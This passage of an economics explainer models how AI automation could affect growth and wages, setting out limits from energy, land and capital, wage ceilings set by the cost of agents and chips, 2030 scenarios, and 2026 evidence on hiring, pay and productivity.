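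A quick transition could therefore produce explosive growth for a while even without a self-sustaining loop. With the same σ, automating 90 percent of tasks would eventually multiply output 100-fold. That is growth of 58 percent a year if spread evenly over 10 years, 26 percent over 20 years, and 12 percent over 40 years. This calculation assumes a vast supply of machines as well as capable software. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold.

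Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030. He argues that his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is almost entirely about this date, and that their model should produce his growth rate if given his assumptions.

That can be checked roughly. With capital's share of income constant, growth in their model is about

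improvement of people + yearly reduction in human tasks ÷ (1 − σ)

At a σ of 0.3, 30 percent growth requires AI to take over about 18 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. The historical rate is 1.7 percent, and the rate in the computer industry is about 4 percent. McCluskey's forecast implies a pace faster than 18 percent, so he is right that the model wouldn't predict slow growth under his assumptions.

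But the check also exposes a gap in McCluskey's argument, because he doesn't estimate how much limits such as energy would slow growth. Trammell and Korinek explain that if automation outpaces the production of machines, machines become the scarce input. Growth then depends on the investment rate and on B, the output per unit of capital in Y = BK. A robot that could do any job in 2030 would remove the shortage of human labor, but 30 percent growth would still need investment of something like 40 percent of output and equipment that produces output worth its own cost every year.

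His date for robots is also early compared with similar technologies. Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI now learns new skills much faster than it did in 2005, so this comparison may be too pessimistic, but a single forecast of 2030 should still have a wide margin of error.

### The limits on building

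A shortage can cap output permanently or only delay its growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use the long history of accelerating growth to estimate a 40 percent chance of hitting some new bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. After examining energy, land and capital, they lower that estimate substantially. Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not.

**Construction time.** Data centers, power plants and chip factories produce nothing until they are finished. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly. The Y = BK example suggests a larger effect. With 40 percent investment, a B of 1 and 10 percent depreciation, growth falls as follows:

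| Years between paying for equipment and using it | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 |

Each year's new equipment comes from the smaller output of an earlier year, so the delay lowers the growth rate until building gets faster, though it doesn't cap output. Installing chips in a finished data center takes weeks or months, while building a new factory takes years. An economy that needs both will grow at a rate between the top and bottom of the table, unless robots learn to build much faster than people do.

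China's economy is the best precedent for rapid building. It sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think it plausible that AI could help double that peak. However, China could buy advanced machines and copy methods from richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do.

**Chip factories** look like a temporary constraint. None of the sources of growth above requires the number of factories to stay fixed, and spending on information processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of US GDP, so money could be shifted to it from other uses. The tight supply of memory until 2028 shows how long the constraint can last.

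**Power.** The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, by Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, and more than 5,000 times by Trammell and Korinek's. If energy use grew in proportion to output, 30 percent annual growth would use all of it in 26 to 32 years. People couldn't capture all that light, which also grows crops, but the limit is high enough to allow a long period of explosive growth.

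The pace of expansion becomes a problem much sooner. If OpenAI's data centers reached 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, then within ten years of that date the company would use more energy than the whole world uses today. Either its growth will slow well before then or each chip will have to do far more with the same power.

**Minerals and other natural resources.** The rare-earth metals used in electronics are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so Trammell and Korinek expect that enough energy for mining and refining would prevent a permanent shortage. Natural resources as a whole earn less than 5 percent of income. If that share stays fixed and machines do all the work, their model gives

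growth = growth of ideas ÷ resource share

If ideas grow 1 percent a year, a 5 percent share for energy and materials allows 20 percent growth, a 10 percent share allows 10 percent, and a 20 percent share allows 5 percent. The share could well rise during a boom, because energy and materials are hard to replace quickly. If the economy can't do without them even in the long run, growth eventually slows to the rate at which technology gets more out of the same resources. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first.

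**Land.** Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If they expanded in proportion to output, growth of 30 percent a year would fill the rest in 16 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI won't create more land, so geography will still limit the production of energy and physical goods. But a data center or a taller building produces far more per square kilometer than most land does now. Land therefore limits the supply of some things, such as houses by the sea, long before it limits total output.

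General-purpose robots have to start from a small base. Suppose factories make one million in 2030 and double production every year. By the end of 2037 they will have made about 255 million, which could supply the hours of roughly a billion full-time workers if they ran nonstop. Two years later the total would pass a billion robots. Even if McCluskey is right about 2030, robots would become a large part of the world's workforce only in the second half of the 2030s, and only if their makers could double production every year. Starting with 100,000 robots instead would delay this by a little over three years.

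## Working out what happens to wages

### Twice as many workers

Suppose a country's workforce doubles overnight while its buildings, machines and technology stay the same. In a competitive economy, a worker earns what the last worker hired adds to output. With the standard production function, that is

wage = (1 − θ) × A × (K ÷ L)^θ

With θ at 0.4, halving the capital per worker multiplies the wage by 2^(−0.4), or 0.76, so pay falls about 24 percent. Total output rises 52 percent, and so do the earnings of each machine, because there are now twice as many workers per machine. Those higher earnings attract investment, and as the country builds more equipment, each worker has more to work with and pay recovers. Once the capital stock has also doubled, the wage is back where it started.

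This example treats all workers as interchangeable, but today's agents mostly do knowledge work. In the running example, they add 40 percent to the American supply of it. If nobody changes occupation and capital stays fixed, the formula for two kinds of work gives these changes in pay:

| σ between knowledge work and everything else | Pay for knowledge work | Pay for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −57 percent | +33 percent |
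| 0.5 | −38 percent | +22 percent |
| 1 | −20 percent | +12 percent |

Output rises by 9 to 12 percent in all three rows, so a modest gain for the economy can come with a very large shift in who earns the income. The shift is temporary if people and capital can adjust. If a fifth of the knowledge workers move to other jobs and the capital stock grows by a fifth, the economy has 20 percent more of every input and everyone's pay returns to its old level. Both adjustments take years, and the growth in capital may not happen at all if the new workers are machines.

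### When the new workers are machines

Human newcomers don't use up a country's savings by existing. An AI worker does, because it runs on chips that somebody has to buy. Savers can put their money into a truck for a human driver or into chips for another agent, and they'll choose whichever earns more. If an agent can do any job a person can, investors keep building agents until

wage = return on capital × cost of the equipment for one AI worker

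In an earlier example, the chips and robot that replace one person cost $115,000. If investors need 11.5 percent of that a year to cover wear and a normal profit, a person competing with the machine can earn about $13,000 a year, plus the cost of the machine's electricity and repairs.

More saving no longer fixes this, because part of each new dollar buys ordinary equipment, which raises wages, and part buys more AI workers, who share that equipment. Capital per worker, human or artificial, stops rising. It falls when AI workers get cheaper. In the standard production function, halving their cost cuts the wage by 24 percent. This is why wages fall along with computer prices in Hanson's model. The argument holds only if machines can do everything. As long as some essential tasks need people, extra capital makes those people scarcer relative to capital and raises their pay.

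### The ceiling on pay

A simpler limit applies even if AI can do only a few tasks. For a task that AI does as well as a person, no employer will pay the person more than the AI costs:

highest hourly pay = price of an agent-hour ÷ net labor per agent-hour

In the running example, an hour of an agent's time costs $15 to $30 and replaces half an hour of human work, so the wage ceiling is $30 to $60 an hour. If the agent were less reliable and replaced only six minutes of work, the ceiling would be $150 to $300, which would affect few workers' wages. If the cost of the same performance fell tenfold, the original ceiling of $30 to $60 would drop to between $3 and $6.

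The price of an agent-hour includes rent on scarce chips, which can be far above the chips' cost. Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour to own and run, but drug companies will pay $10 an hour to use it. Its owner won't rent it to a bookkeeping firm for $2. If replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes one hour of chip time, the bookkeeper can still earn up to $10 an hour. When chipmakers catch up with demand, the rent falls toward $1, and so does the most the bookkeeper can earn.

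Chip rents rose about 30 percent in early 2026, and the memory shortage will probably last until 2028, so scarcity could keep the ceiling on wages high for several years. Better software lowers the ceiling by reducing the chip time each task needs. If a task needs a tenth as much chip time as before and rent rises 30 percent, the ceiling still falls by 87 percent.

### A race between automation and capital

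Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put these forces into one model. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines can handle increasingly complex tasks over time. A machine can replace a person one for one in any task it can do, but σ between tasks is below 1, so the economy needs every task.

The next table uses their equations with σ set to 0.5 and a fixed number of workers. A wage of 1 is what a person would produce with no machines.

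| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 6 | Wage with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 percent | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 percent | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 75 percent | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 90 percent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation moves the economy down the table, and investment moves it to the right. At first, machines raise wages because the output of automated tasks becomes plentiful while human work stays scarce. But if automation jumps from 50 to 75 percent of tasks while there are still only three machines per worker, the wage falls from 2.3 to 1.0. People are then a quarter of the combined workforce of people and machines, and a quarter of the tasks still need them, so they are no longer scarce and earn only what a machine earns. Doubling the number of machines would raise the wage to 2.6.

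No amount of investment raises wages in the last row, because once machines can do everything, a person's work is worth the same as one machine's, however many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of this race. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, growth is up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many cognitive jobs but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse in that case too, then recover once enough capital has accumulated. A fall in wages during a burst of automation therefore wouldn't show whether the fall was permanent.

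Society could also choose to keep some jobs human, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. In the model, slowing automation can also help workers, but the economy gives up a growing fraction of its output.

### Pay as the value of saved computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches what sounds like a more comfortable conclusion. He assumes that AI can eventually do any job if it gets enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. People go on working and earning, because a person who does a job frees chips to do something else:

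wage = output from one unit of computing power × computing power needed to replace the worker

This is the same ceiling on pay, with the chips valued at what they would produce elsewhere. If better software halves the computing power needed for every job, each chip also produces twice as much, so the two changes cancel and wages stay the same. A person's pay falls if AI improves faster at their job than at other jobs, and rises if it improves more slowly.

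Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. Energy, food, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts, court work and academic economics may be supplementary. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. That work pays less than the computing power needed to automate it would cost, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

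Comparative advantage guarantees people a job, but it doesn't guarantee that their pay will rise. Two countries gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so some people argue that humans should always have something to sell. Restrepo agrees that they will. But the supply of AI work keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so leaving any bottleneck to people alone would hold back the whole economy.

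Labor's share of income then falls toward zero, because wages stop growing while output keeps growing. The share can't exceed human computing power divided by the combined computing power of people and chips. If each brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the low end of the range Restrepo cites, 8 billion people have roughly 400 times the computing power of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If chips' computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, it would match people's in about six years and reach 99 times theirs in about 11, when labor's share could be at most 1%. If a brain performs 10^18 operations a second, both dates would be about seven years later. These dates apply only if AI can do all bottleneck work by then, and if replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does.

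The two models' results are closer than "wages collapse" and "people keep earning" suggest. In both, a worker in a fully automated economy earns what the replacement machine would earn. Restrepo emphasizes that average pay ends up higher than before such AI existed, while Korinek and Suh emphasize the fall from the peak. Both results appear in the table, where the wage under full automation is no lower than in an economy without machines but can be a fifth of the wage in a partly automated one. Today's economy is partly automated, so the fall from the peak is more relevant to people working now.

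### Land, energy and subsistence

People could go back to working for one another and ignore the machines, but only if they still had the land, energy and materials they need. Those would also be in demand for building and running machines.

Suppose machines do nearly all the work, land has a weight of 5 percent in production, and the number of machines grows a thousandfold with no new ideas. Wages fall by 29 percent measured in goods in general, which people might survive. But the rent on land rises about 700-fold, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. If the land that grows a worker's food now rents for 2 percent of that worker's pay, the rent would take the entire wage once the number of machines had grown 50-fold. If the number of machines grows 30 percent a year, that takes about 15 years.

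Korinek and Suh find the same tendency when they add a factor in fixed supply, such as minerals. Growth slows, wages do worse than they would without the scarcity, and the economy can eventually stagnate and wages collapse.

The calculation is deliberately harsh. New ideas would raise crop yields and let machines produce more from each hectare, and the supply of solar energy is enormous relative to present use. In their main model without fixed factors, Korinek and Suh also find that automating research raises the returns to everything, including labor. Wages would therefore fall below subsistence only if a long machine boom coincided with near-complete automation and slow progress in using resources. An early version of this is most likely in electricity, because data centers can bid for power much faster than anyone can build power plants. Wages below subsistence would mean starvation only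 for people with no other income.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The theories describe where wages end up, while Korinek and colleagues try to model the next few years, including layoffs and job searches. Their model divides American workers into a cognitive group, which AI affects, and everyone else. AI either does a task alone or helps a person do it faster, and may create some new tasks for people. Displaced workers look for jobs in both groups but have a harder time finding one outside their own. Cognitive wages adjust slowly, closing half the gap to their market level each year.

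The scenarios share the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and differ in what happens next:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
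| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but total labor income is almost unchanged because labor's share of GDP is 45 percent instead of 60, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Owners of capital receive essentially the whole gain. Cognitive workers as a group, including those without jobs, earn 31 percent less, and other workers gain nearly as much in total as cognitive workers lose. Restoring the cognitive group's income would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, which is close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare and more than any country has ever transferred in response to a new technology.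 After those transfers, everyone else would still be more than 20 percent ahead.

Average pay depends heavily on how fast the economy can add capital. As an approximation,

change in average wage = productivity gain on all work − ⅔ × rise in the rental price of capital

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the work at 0.45 log points lower cost, a gain of 5.4 percent. The rental price of capital rises 4.6 percent, which takes up about 3 points of that gain and leaves workers a little over 2. If capital were unlimited at today's price, workers would keep the whole gain. In the model's main setting, the capital stock grows 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental price. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9 percent below its path without AI if the capital stock grows only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise, and 30 percent above that path if capital is unlimited.

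Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if their wages could adjust instantly, pay would fall 42 percent and only 2.6 percent would be unemployed. If wages took seven years to close half the gap, pay would end up 3 percent higher, but 24 percent would be out of work.

AI's effect on research is small in all three scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Research funding follows a preset path as a share of GDP, so AI expands research only by making the economy bigger, and new ideas take decades to add up. The model also leaves out the loop in which research improves AI itself, which Korinek and colleagues treat as part of the scenario's assumed cost savings. They call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

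Two other simplifications affect the wage figures. The model leaves out advances in robotics, so the 34 percent gain for other workers depends on nobody automating their jobs before 2030. The cognitive group also covers 62 percent of workers, including nurses and teachers, whose work is partly physical or personal. If AI mostly affects programmers and office staff, their losses will be much larger than the group average.

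Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median respondent expects AI to match a professional by 2030 on six of eight named tasks, which range from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expects people to use AI for only 40 percent of the work it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search. Putting the survey answers into the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of respondents ranges from 3 to 19 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents expect AI to save no time on tasks that suit it. The survey is evidence of what the public expects, which may affect career choices and votes, but it is weak evidence of what AI will do.

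### Jobs and pay in 2026

So far, the clearest change is in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

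Experienced workers show no comparable gap. There is also no sign of mass displacement, since employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew 4 percent, against 6 percent overall. The gap for young workers comes from companies hiring fewer of them, not pushing more of them out, as separation rates fell. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. This fits Furman's view that in his old office he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 current and future PhDs.

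It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Brookings describes research that found job postings in occupations exposed to AI began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, adds pandemic over-hiring and remote work as possible causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that controlling for exposure to interest rates barely changes their result, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, but they had returned to their earlier relative position by late 2022, so the later decline is much more than a correction of that boom.

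Two weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts the estimated effect for the most exposed fifth from 18 percent to 9. This comparison may remove part of the real effect, if AI hurts young graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, but something other than AI could also have hurt them. In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was also only about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 percent in the payroll data. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), an October analysis from the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but the size of the national effect is still unclear.

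The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between exposed and other jobs, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that pay in exposed industries had grown faster than the national average. Dallas Express reports growth of 8.5 percent in those industries since fall 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, while their employment fell about 1 percent. But Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily, with no effect on employment. They find the largest losses among low earners.

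Some of this conflict may arise because average pay changes when the mix of workers changes. If junior staff earn half as much as seniors and fall from 20 to 15 percent of a company's workforce, average pay rises almost 3 percent without anyone getting a raise. That is more than the entire difference the Dallas Fed found. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoid the problem by following people who stayed at the same company, and find that their pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs.

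We would expect stable pay and weaker hiring early on if wages adjust slowly, because it's easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut someone's salary. We would also expect them if AI has had little effect so far and young people are having a bad few years for other reasons. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, so we can't use current data to tell which is right. A fall in starting salaries in exposed jobs would be an early sign that the ceiling on pay has begun to hold wages down, because employers can lower an offer more easily than an existing wage.

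### Who owns the chips

AI workers earn no wages, so the growing share of national income from their work goes to whoever owns the chips and the models that run on them. Two economies with the same AI and the same wages could therefore have very different living standards for ordinary people, depending on how widely they share that ownership.

The extreme scenario gives a sense of how much a person would need to own. A cognitive worker who keeps the job earns 11.5 percent less than without AI. The net return on each dollar of capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, or by 28 percent. To break even, that worker would have to get about 29 percent of income from investments to begin with. For someone with the group's average loss of 31 percent, which includes unemployment, the figure is 53 percent. Few people of working age are close to either. (Total capital income rises by 81 percent in the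 scenario, but most of that goes to people who put more money in.)

Owners of chips may do much better than owners of capital in general, though Korinek and colleagues' model doesn't separate the two groups. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and then, after an adjustment that could take a long time, about the same as any other capital. Scarce chips keep AI expensive, which holds up pay for workers it could replace, perhaps accountants, but they also let chip owners collect a large rent. Plentiful chips lower both that rent and the limit that AI's cost puts on those workers' pay. Workers whose tasks AI can't do, perhaps electricians, gain from plentiful chips because they get cheaper AI to work with and face no new competitor.

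The same applies between countries. A company that replaces local accountants with agents in a foreign data center turns domestic wages into payments abroad. Its customers gain from lower prices, but the home country's government can no longer tax those wages and may have little claim on the income that replaced them. Retraining moves people between jobs without giving them any of the income from the agents. Taxes on capital income, public investment funds or broad share ownership would give them a share, and they are easier to set up while most voters and most tax revenue still depend on wages.

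## Testing the estimate against data and forecasts

### From growth rates to levels

The quickest way to check a growth claim is to calculate how many times as large the economy's output would be by some date. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest choosing the level of output first and then working out the growth rate needed to reach it. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year. One that grows 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. At 30 percent a year, it is 51 times as large after 15 years.

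If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level. For example, if growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 percent a year over the next ten years, and a tenfold increase requires 25 percent.

The running example's 10 percent gain in US output adds 3.2 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over three years, but only 1 point if it takes ten. Growth of 10 percent a year for 15 years would multiply output by 4.2, compared with 1.35 at the usual 2 percent, so AI would have to make the economy about three times as large as it would otherwise be. Under the ceiling formula with free movement of workers, even unlimited AI labor could do that only if it took over tasks that make up 55 percent of the economy's costs if σ is 0.3, or 43 percent if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work makes up only about a third, so the rest would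 have to come from robots, faster discovery or a great deal of new capital.

### Five assumptions and a bet

People who build AI often expect faster growth than this. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* on growth of 30 percent or more.

Moll and Imas, both economists, don't doubt the technology. They describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun. They also accept that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth once capital replaces labor. But they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast. In their view, double-digit growth needs five assumptions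 to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

If the five were independent and each had a 72 percent chance, the chance of all five holding would be about one in five. The actual chance is higher because they aren't independent. An AI that could automate research would also help to design robots and install software.

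A bet that Moll made in August 2026 also has a break-even probability of one in five. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Using the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession can't decide the bet, and the population figure counts only humans. However, the bet is a weak test of the 4 to 5 percent baseline, because Moll would win even if income per person grew 10 percent a year from 2027 through 2033 and nearly doubled.

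### Adoption, reorganization and regulation

The first assumption depends on how quickly firms put AI to work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Gowder, summarizing the same data, adds that more than 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. The share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much they use it, and surveys cited in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) suggest that use remains shallow even where adoption is broad. Workers may be ahead of their employers in using AI. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

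Handing a whole workflow to AI costs more than handing over a single task, because the firm first has to connect the AI to its own systems. Soto and colleagues call this a fixed cost of adjustment and note that nobody can observe it directly. Suppose a hospital spends $2 million on integration, and agents that cost $200,000 a year to run replace $600,000 worth of work a year. The hospital recovers its investment in five years. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, the payback time falls only to about three and a half years, because the integration still costs $2 million. Falling AI prices may therefore speed up adoption much less than they increase the number of agents.

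Earlier technologies took decades to spread and raise productivity. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but according to Inference Magazine, electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920, and its largest effects on productivity took 40 years to arrive. Factories had to change their layout and methods to benefit fully.

Those who expect faster growth have good replies. Offices can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have, agents can do some of the integration themselves, and new firms can organize around agents from the start. Fast growth may also require only limited automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in Epoch AI's GATE model surges more easily than expected. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes a GATE result in which growth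 may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.

But GATE reaches that result through enormous AI investment, with an optimal level of about $25 trillion for 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts that year's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion, not all of it for AI. Ege Erdil, who led work on the model, has said he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

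Some historical evidence also supports the optimists. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with industry, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. But those countries, like China, caught up by copying richer ones, which the first economy to run on AI workers won't be able to do.

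Regulation can keep AI out of tasks it does well. In a 2025 study that Cunningham summarizes, economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would raise Europe's productivity by about 1 percent over five years. Rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could reduce that gain by more than 30 percent if they halved AI's reach in the areas they cover. That is only about 0.3 percent of output, but the same rules would cause a far larger loss if AI were more capable. Suppose AI could take over 95 percent of the economy's costs and the law reserved 20 of those percentage points for people. With σ at 0.5 and free movement of workers, the ceiling on output would fall from 400 to 16 times its initial level. A loss that large would give governments a strong reason to relax the rules, especially if rival countries already had.

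### Spending and demand

The second assumption is that the Baumol effect stays weak. Real GDP growth is roughly the sum of each sector's growth weighted by its share of spending. If automated goods grow 30 percent a year and everything else grows 2 percent, total growth reaches 10 percent only while automated goods make up 29 percent of spending. With σ at 0.5, their prices fall so fast that their share drops to 11 percent within five years, and total growth falls to 5 percent even though their output still grows 30 percent a year.

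This slowdown could be avoided if AI keeps automating new tasks or if consumers shift their spending toward the cheap goods. Moll and Imas expect spending to move instead toward messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which buyers want a person to provide. Better benchmark scores won't settle this disagreement, because it is as much about consumers' tastes as about AI.

The third assumption concerns demand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who would buy the extra output if AI did most of the work and wages collapsed. He pictures an island where 100 workers and 10 owners of capital live on fish and coconuts. If machines did all the fishing, the workers would have nothing to spend, and the 10 owners could eat only a limited amount of fish.

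Moll and Imas argue that adding a million AI agents to the economy would therefore differ from adding a million immigrants. The immigrants would spread out over farms, kitchens and offices and spend most of what they earned, while the agents would be concentrated in the tasks AI can do and their earnings would go to the owners of chips and models.

The best reply to the worry that weak demand will limit growth is that owners can buy more machines instead of consuming the extra output themselves. Very fast growth needs that kind of saving anyway, around 40 percent of output in the earlier examples. Total labor income also barely changes in the extreme 2030 scenario from Korinek and colleagues, so workers as a group could keep buying what they buy now. Weak demand seems more likely to cause recessions along the way than to limit growth permanently. If AI companies' sales fell short of their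 expectations for a year or two, investment could fall sharply, and growth would fall with it.

### Cyberattacks and research

The fourth assumption matters less for the arithmetic than the others. Ten percent growth adds $2.9 trillion a year to US output, so attacks would have to cause about $1.5 trillion in additional losses every year to halve it. A single disaster would lower the level of output, and growth could resume from there. The more serious danger is that attacks would make banks, hospitals and power companies unwilling to give agents access to their systems, which would slow adoption. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

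The fifth assumption isn't strictly necessary. Once machines do all the work, output can grow 10 percent a year without faster discovery if people invest 20 percent of it, each dollar of capital produces 75 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Moll and Imas's own textbook example also relies on replacing labor with capital. But if automation is only partial, faster research matters much more. METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models twice as fast covers only one narrow kind of research.

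### The official data in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff mostly completed in June 2026, gives the broadest picture of the effects so far. It finds that investment in data centers has climbed sharply and that prices of memory chips, software and other goods have risen enough to raise headline inflation. AI adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs are small and mixed, with some signs of an effect among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Even so, Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity.

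In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the improvement in productivity since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but this relationship explains little of the overall improvement. Soto and colleagues also find higher productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends have been fairly consistent over time, so recent AI is unlikely to be the cause.

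Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder grew only 0.2 percent over the year. Fortune (2026) reports that productivity growth slowed in the first quarter of 2026.

By contrast, St. Louis Fed researchers, who have surveyed workers about the hours AI saves them, think AI may already have raised productivity, according to Gulf Times. Their estimate relies on what workers say, and an hour saved on writing a report adds no output if the report then waits a week for approval. Controlled experiments may also overstate the gains in ordinary workplaces. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experimenters often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it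 well.

### What GDP leaves out

US statistics also miss part of the AI boom. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical chip. Nvidia designs the chip in the US, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it, and sells it abroad to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data center then buys the finished product for $50,000.

US GDP includes the data center's $50,000 as domestic spending and subtracts the same amount as an import. It should also include a $30,000 export for Nvidia's contribution, but the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it, so customs officials recorded no export. Measured GDP therefore doesn't change, even though Americans created $30,000 of value. Epoch AI confirmed its analysis with the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP. Taiwan, where much of the manufacturing happens, correctly leaves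 Nvidia's contribution out of its own figures, so no country's GDP includes it.

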